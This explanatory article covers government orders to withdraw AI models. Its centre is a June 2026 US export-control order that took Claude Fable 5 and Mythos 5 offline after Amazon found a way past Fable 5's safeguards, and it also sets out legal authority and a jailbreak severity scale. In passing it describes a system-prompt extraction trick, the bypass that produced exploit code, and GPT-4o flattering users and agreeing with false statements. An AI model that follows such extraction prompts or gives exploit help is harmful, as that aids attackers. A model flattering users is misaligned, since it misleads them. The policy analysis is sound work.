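# Government requests and orders to withdraw an AI model: legal authority, precedents and the conflict with developer autonomy

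## What it means to withdraw an AI model, and who can demand it

Governments have begun to ask or order AI developers to fix models already in public use, limit who may use them, or take them out of service. Whether they may do this, and under what authority, is still largely unsettled.

Withdrawing a model, or "de-deploying" it, means ending access for some or all of the users who already had it. In the central case, in June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for all users. The government lifted the order after 18 days, a few days after letting some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Export controls were not designed for AI models already in use, and most other recorded demands also rest on laws made for other purposes or on no law at all.

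### Which models a developer can withdraw

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model, so how far a withdrawal reaches depends on who has copies of the weights.

Claude Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers that Anthropic or a cloud partner controls. Customers send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the developer can end access by no longer answering requests. When a model has several hosts, access has to be shut off at each one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as places where the company still had to re-enable the model after restoring it on its own services. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, concludes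 from the June order that a government can remove a hosted model at any time without notice, and that customers usually have no remedy in contract.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can delete the download page, but copies already downloaded keep running on other people's machines. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) excludes such models from its scheme for withdrawals because the restrictions it describes are "largely unenforceable" for them. A hosted model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen or leaked. Large deployments mostly run on clusters that cloud companies own, so a cloud company could shut down a customer's copy even where the developer cannot. This would not work for a model small enough to run on someone's own hardware.

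### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A government's complaint may concern a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, more than the model itself. Some safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. Others are separate from the model, such as classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

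A jailbreak can be harmless. Many chatbots work from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation and may tell the model to keep private. Suppose a model refuses to reveal these instructions, but then provides them when the user asks for a French translation of everything above. The user has jailbroken the trained refusal, though a classifier that compared each answer with the system prompt might still catch it. Anthropic does not treat this trick as a cybersecurity risk and publishes its own system prompts.

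How much a jailbreak matters depends on whether it is narrow and unlocks a single behaviour, or universal and unlocks a whole class of them. Developers also leave room for error. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. This "safety margin" also means that users have ordinary requests refused.

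After the June order, Anthropic drafted a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. The same jailbreak can score differently over time. For example, one that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have ranked as severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. It scores zero now that every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic had just lost two models over a jailbreak it considered minor, so it had an interest in which baseline the scale used. Its underlying complaint is still fair, because without a shared measure of severity, neither side can say in advance which jailbreak justifies a withdrawal.

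### From a patch to a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote their paper for cases where testing before release missed a danger or where a danger has grown since. They call the responses "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often anyone may use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. They present these as a set of tools that a developer can choose from and combine. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), describes the measures as a spectrum. A rough ranking of the measures by how much users lose is useful for judging a government's demand.

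Patching a safeguard is the least disruptive option. Before the government lifted the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own account, blocks the technique at issue in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives a parallel from road safety. When the US regulator recalled two million Teslas in December 2023, the company updated their software and every car stayed on the road.

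Disabling a feature goes further but leaves the rest of the model available. A developer can cut off the model's access to the web and other tools, stop customers from fine-tuning it (training it further for their own purposes), or reduce the amount of text it handles at once.

Limits on users or regions take the whole model away from some people. A blocklist excludes particular users or groups, while an allowlist admits only those on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's block on users in Italy as an early example. Either method works only if the developer can tell its users apart. The June order covered foreign nationals, wherever they were, and Anthropic cut off everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A demand to block only some users can therefore amount to a complete shutdown if the developer can't identify them.

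A rollback keeps the service running on an earlier version of the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and users soon reported empty flattery and agreement with plainly false statements. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. A rollback does not help if the older version has the same flaw, and it can break products built on the newer one, for instance if they use prompts too long for the older model. The ranking is only rough, because for most people a rollback is still milder than a regional ban is for people in the region.

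The last option is to take the model offline. *M-CARE* (2026), a set of case reports on misbehaving AI models, describes the GPT-4o rollback as the first documented emergency intervention of its kind, but companies had taken whole models offline well before 2025. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been out long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to shut down a model that other businesses depend on, since a sudden shutdown can break customers' products and in some industries endanger lives. Shutdowns also vary in severity, from removing the model from the market, to destroying it, to barring its re-release until independent reviewers approve.

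Much of the 2023 paper covers what a developer should prepare in advance: thresholds for action, contract terms that permit an interruption, fallback systems for safety-critical customers, and someone with authority to withdraw the model when the chief executive is unavailable. The paper also explains that a developer might not act because it would lose money and customers to a less cautious competitor. This is one reason to want someone outside the company to demand the withdrawal.

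Later work has extended these ideas more than it has tested them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) includes revoking access in a wider emergency plan that also covers outside experts and reviews after the event. *AI Debris* (2026) adds the question of who is responsible for risks that remain after a withdrawal. Developers' own procedures are less complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that keeps full market removal "as a last resort", and faults it for not specifying what would trigger removal. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures to slow use, suspend a customer, retire a version and end the service, and found four vendors that offer them in part. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) was still calling for standard playbooks.

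### Four kinds of demand

People often have the technical means to stop an AI system but lack the authority to do so. Perez used two language models to classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible and the harm was informational, economic or social, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional. The count is rough because models did the classification, but it suggests that who makes a demand matters as much as the technical measure it calls for.

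Any official, from a minister to a single legislator, can request that a developer withdraw a model. Refusing carries no stated legal penalty, but the official may control something else the developer wants or have stronger powers to use later. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements on model testing. Courts usually have nothing to review in these cases, because a request is not a binding decision.

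The word "request" can be misleading. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a provider withdraw a general-purpose model, but a provider that does not comply risks a fine, so the request is effectively an order. South Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" is harder to classify. The head of a central agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause.

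An order under an existing general law comes from an agency that already has power over some field, such as exports, consumer protection or personal data. That law sets the penalty for refusal. The order takes effect immediately, without a judge's approval, and a court reviews it only afterwards, if at all. Perez takes aviation as his model. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause, and let it fly again only after specified corrections. Later review by a court can be a weak remedy. In 2010, a judge blocked a six-month halt on deepwater drilling that the US Interior Department had imposed after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, criticizing it as a "blanket moratorium". The department replaced the order with another that had the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt.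 Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and drilling permits fell sharply.

Each AI law names the authority that can issue orders under it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the competent agency require the suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. South Korea's AI act lets the science minister order an operator to end a violation, and refusal can bring an administrative fine. Courts in the jurisdiction can review these decisions. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine that the Commission imposes on a model provider. Powers to stop an AI system are rare. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. He found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that lets anyone halt a running system.

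A judge issues a court injunction at the request of a party, which may be a government, a competitor or an injured person. An injunction requires the most proof beforehand. For a preliminary injunction, US federal courts require irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible. A party that refuses to comply can be held in contempt of court, and appeals go to higher courts. Compliance can stay in dispute long after the order. A judge ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, and Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025, an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case. A developer can also ask a judge for an injunction to block a government's order, as the offshore-services company Hornbeck did with the drilling halt.

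### What developer autonomy covers

Where no law provides otherwise, the developer decides whether and when to release a model, how to design the model and its safeguards, whom to accept as a customer, and what customers may do under its terms of use. "Developer autonomy" is shorthand for these four kinds of control and is not itself a legal right.

Government demands can limit different parts of a developer's autonomy. An order to patch a classifier overrides a design choice, while a ban on foreign users overrides the developer's choice of customers and may leave the design unchanged. Governments can also press for fewer restrictions, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms on which the military may use Claude. Developers also give up some control by agreement. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval rights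 over the customers for their most advanced systems. As Perez notes, Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute lays down a fair and transparent process, so the dispute is over who decides, on what evidence, and under which law.

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, and regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Google faced a request over its open-weight model Gemma in 2025, and OpenAI faced one over GPT-5.6 in 2026. Many governments pressed for the same fix to the image tool of xAI's chatbot Grok. Of these demands, only the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, unavailable worldwide.

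## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and had withdrawn both by Friday night. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Any customer who signed up could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic, the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Releasing it to the public therefore made sense only if Fable 5's safeguards worked.

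The Irish Times reported that the US administration had been able to use Mythos for several weeks before its release and did not prevent it from being released. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that testers, including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine models before release but gave it no power to block them.

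Trust between Anthropic and the government was already low, partly because of a separate dispute with the Pentagon and partly because of concerns about who had access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had launched that model in April with 12 partners, and later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the company then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecoms company at the government's request. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says the company revoked access without any such threat.

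### From Amazon's report to the letter

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards after the launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, who are familiar with Amazon, chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned it on Thursday, 11 June, during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. The sources for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies called that evening and the next morning. Amazon has declined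 to discuss the conversations.

The next day's phone calls matter most to the dispute but are the worst documented part of the case. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Digital Today, relaying a Politico story, reports a request to withdraw the models "within 24 hours" and says that chief executive Dario Amodei took the government's call only after an hour and a quarter. The 90-minute deadline comes from unnamed sources on the company's side, and Anthropic's public statements don't mention it. Some later summaries, such as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes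 as the time allowed to comply with the written order, but by the Anthropic source's account the 90 minutes ended at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the order arrived.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026),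 a Reuters report.

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that his letter gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic said it contained no specific details of the security concern. Reuters reported that Lutnick cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. These accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the category of risk mentioned in the export rules but omitted the facts behind it.

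### Why everyone lost access

The order did not bar US citizens in the United States from using either model. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so blocking users abroad would not have been enough. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality and faced criminal penalties for any mistake, so it cut off access for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, while Anthropic's other models stayed online.

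*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports a US official's account suggesting that the worldwide shutdown was intended, rather than a side effect of missing identity checks. According to the official, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This is one unnamed official's recollection, but it is awkward for the government's side to volunteer, since it implies that officials used an export rule to end domestic use. If it is accurate, better nationality checks would not have satisfied the government.

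### Did Anthropic refuse?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the government's side on X the next day. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides found the jailbreak, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or "de-deploy" the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks put his name to this, unlike most of the other people who talked to reporters, but his account is second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, where he presents it as what he believes after conversations with people inside and outside government.

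Unnamed officials support his account. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, as Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also reports.

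A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue. According to Demir (2026), the source said that Anthropic immediately tried to find out what the threat was "so we could remediate it", and that it had completed testing with the government before release and had the government's approval to deploy Fable 5.

"Refused" could mean that Anthropic declined to take the models down voluntarily or that it declined to fix the flaw. It almost certainly declined to take them down. Sources on both sides describe a demand to do so, the models were still running when the letter arrived, and the company argued publicly that evening that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. Whether it also refused to fix the flaw is much less certain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos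 and Fable AI restrictions*, citing Politico, reports that Amodei spent three phone calls arguing that the bypass did not free the model from its guardrails. Officials could easily have heard that as a refusal. If the 90-minute deadline was real, Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in time, so a demand to fix or withdraw the models would in practice have been a demand to withdraw them, although a promise to start work or a temporary pause might still have been enough.

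Anthropic already had Amazon's finding when it complained that it got no details, because Amazon had reported the finding to the company first. By Friday evening, Anthropic also said that the government had given it verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. By its own account, it lacked a written statement of the evidence and confirmation that the order was based on Amazon's report.

Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release beforehand or only didn't object to it. In Axios's story of 13 June, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government did not object. Demir's summary of Axios's reporting that day already includes the claim that the government approved it. On 15 June Axios reported that Anthropic itself claimed explicit approval, and a person close to the company told Reuters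 much the same. None of these reports cites a document. It isn't obvious what an approval would have committed the government to under a voluntary scheme.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the Fable jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The scope of the order gives some support to the idea that foreign access was a concern. That concern explains the inclusion of Mythos 5 better than the Fable 5 jailbreak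 does, because Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners.

In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when the government had first raised its concern with the developer, whether it had sought a voluntary pause or fix before issuing the order, and whether it had shared the facts behind its concern (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Published accounts still conflict on all three points.

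### What the bypass produced

The technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried to reproduce these results with weaker models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that these three could write the exploit code, as could every other model it tried: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

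Anthropic ran this test itself, and its two newest products depended on the claim being tested. Its post does not give success rates or the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker models matched Fable 5 easily or only occasionally. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. These are expert judgments, and nobody outside the company has published a replication of the test.

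Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is also a little generous. It fits the search for vulnerabilities but fits the exploit code less well. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5's safeguards, published after the models returned, lists exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block. The company's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned minor vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

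Even a perfect replication would show only that what Amazon extracted was available from other models. Officials were worried about what else someone could extract, since the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was far more capable than the models in Anthropic's comparison. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, a flaw in the safeguards matters even if the first person to exploit it obtains nothing new. Anthropic says the technique reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests, and never the dangerous material beyond it. Testing that claim would require pushing the same technique much further against Fable 5, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a test.

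### The repair

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June. Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse by that Tuesday, but the work evidently continued. The US official who spoke to Axios in July said Anthropic first tried to show it had already resolved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency replied that the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads then gradually approved the result.

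The main change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said how many more false alarms programmers now get.

Requests that the classifier blocks fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that test was sound, a blocked user may still get much the same help from the older model, and the repair would add little protection against the outputs Amazon reported. It would mainly stop people from using this route to reach Fable 5's stronger capabilities, which worried the government more than it worried Anthropic.

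The 99% figure also applies to only one technique. Anthropic had said at launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and many security experts agree. Officials were reportedly insisting in June on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they accepted less than that.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post is the only public source for this assessment, and Spencer Fane's later description of it as an independent test draws on the same post. The assessment is in some tension with the US official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first fixes. Both could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a weakness that the government wants fixed.

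### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic drafted a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to make such disputes easier to resolve. It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The published facts are enough to give Amazon's finding a rough score.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if | Amazon's finding |
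|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts | Zero, if Anthropic's replication holds |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Uncertain, perhaps high, since Anthropic called the jailbreak relatively simple |
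| Discoverability | It takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find | Low while the technique stayed confidential, higher if others could easily find it |

The four scores normally add up to a provisional level, but a zero for capability gain makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other three. The result therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's replication. If the government had evidence that the technique took Fable 5 even slightly beyond what other models can do, the other three scores would count, and the simplicity that Anthropic offered as reassurance in June would raise the level.

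The draft also lets assessors raise the provisional level, but not lower it, if they think the formula understates the danger. Officials worried about what lay behind Fable 5's safeguards could have invoked that clause. Anthropic's published draft does not specify who decides if the developer and the government score a jailbreak differently. For the most severe class, the company promises to start preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not mention taking the model offline.

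### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

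On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would end up with the wrong users. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to reach its remaining partners. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the wider group in the US and abroad, so the government kept some say over who could use Mythos 5 after the legal requirement had ended.

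Anthropic announced four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, designated government partners get expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. The government will also see its threat reports before publication.
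- Anthropic will set up teams for joint research on government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company presented these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not call them conditions. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, however, lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026),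 citing Reuters, also reports that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to these points.

The three commitments in the letter are therefore conditions for keeping the models available, whether or not they were conditions during the negotiations. They overlap heavily with Anthropic's promises on early access, information sharing and common standards. They do not include the joint research teams or the computing power, which Anthropic may have offered voluntarily or the two sides may have agreed on outside the letter. No public document shows that the government would have kept the controls if Anthropic had refused any of this. Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

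### The government's account in July

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation of the order at a House hearing in mid-July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

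Kessler's answer is hard to assess without knowing when the evaluation took place. Jassy spoke to Bessent on 11 June and Lutnick's letter went out the next afternoon, which leaves about a day for new testing. The official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but did not say when that was. CAISI could also have relied on its earlier work with the model. In that case, the government already knew most of what it needed to about the risks when it let the release go ahead, and Amazon's finding was the main change.

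Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order before it went out, and said that "is informed" letters do not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. He told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, which is formally voluntary.

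Five senators were still asking for those standards in a letter published on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They complained that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the outcome out of public view. They gave the administration 30 days to explain how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and what legal authority it relies on when it asks a developer to change a model under threat of export controls.

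## Whether export control law supported the order

Export control law probably supported a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. The Commerce Department has a good claim to control who obtains the weights of a model like Fable 5, and an arguable claim to control some of its answers. It has a much weaker claim to stop foreigners from using the model at all, as the June letter did. A customer sued but dropped the case after the department lifted the order, so that claim remains untested.

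### How a company comes to need a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, which includes the process instructions for an advanced chip but not the chipmaker's customer list.

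An exporter can come to need a licence in three ways:

- The item is on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number, which determines the destinations that need a licence.
- The exporter knows that the item is going to a restricted use or user. This applies to unlisted items too.
- The exporter receives an "is informed" letter, as Anthropic did. It need not have known of any risk beforehand.

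The letter is the fastest of these because it takes effect immediately and the bureau does not have to publish a draft rule and invite comments first (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce had mostly used such letters for hardware. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce fairly regularly sent private letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China when it suspected particular buyers of involvement in work on weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions often followed. In those cases the exporter knew the item, the buyer and the destination. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign user of an online service, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

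The control list was of little use to Lutnick in June 2026. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights and capped chip exports by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown says the rule is under a policy of non-enforcement, while other lawyers say it has been repealed. Lutnick did not rely on it. He could still use a letter because the regulation he chose applies to "any item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), whether or not it is on the control list.

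Congress attached general conditions to all these powers. The Act's statement of policy allows export controls only after "full consideration" of their economic impact and only to the extent necessary. Under it, the system must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", and there should be a clear understanding of which items are controlled. A private letter that stated no facts is hard to reconcile with these conditions. But Congress also wanted the system to be flexible enough to meet new threats and able to stop unapproved transfers quickly, so the policy statement alone would probably not decide a case.

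### The two grounds in the letter

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered sending either model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. "Foreign person" excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a green-card holder could in principle have kept access.

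Lutnick cited two legal grounds: 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the emerging-technology section of the 2018 Act, and 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation on military intelligence. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* mentions 10 U.S.C. 3252 as the law under which Anthropic was reportedly challenging the order. That statute belongs to a different dispute, in which the Pentagon used it to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*).

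Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the President first leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed each technology and whether controls would stop it from spreading, and the process must include a notice and comment period. Commerce then controls the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", either by publishing regulations or by imposing interim controls, such as telling a single company that it now needs a licence.

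Congress therefore expected Commerce to write to individual companies. But the agencies must first identify the technology through the required process, and no public account of the order shows that they had identified frontier models, let alone these two. An identification could have drawn on classified information, but the comment period would have made it hard to keep secret. The wording suggests that Commerce cannot act before the process is finished, since an interim control takes the place of a published regulation and both apply only to technology already identified. The government might still argue that "interim" means it can.

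If the agencies had identified the technology, the worldwide scope would be easier to defend. The Act requires a licence for embargoed countries at a minimum, and lets Commerce go further after considering which countries already face restrictions and who might use the technology. It also lets Commerce exempt certain transactions, including sales of finished products that a company generally offers its customers. A Fable 5 subscription might qualify, but Commerce could still require a licence.

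Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick also cited, requires no earlier identification. Under it, the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence for specific exports when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user of certain countries. The section lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela by name, and also covers two country groups that include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

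The restricted use covers only developing, making, operating or repairing weapons and other military items in support of a military intelligence service. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick never explained which of these uses the models would serve. He may not have needed to, because the risk of an item reaching a restricted user is enough. Those users include any intelligence organisation of the listed countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, which would have obvious reasons to want a model that finds software flaws. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk has a factual basis in the public record.

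But the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. The government's best explanation is the risk of diversion to restricted users, who are covered "wherever located". If Anthropic could not tell its users apart, any foreign account might have been a front for the GRU.

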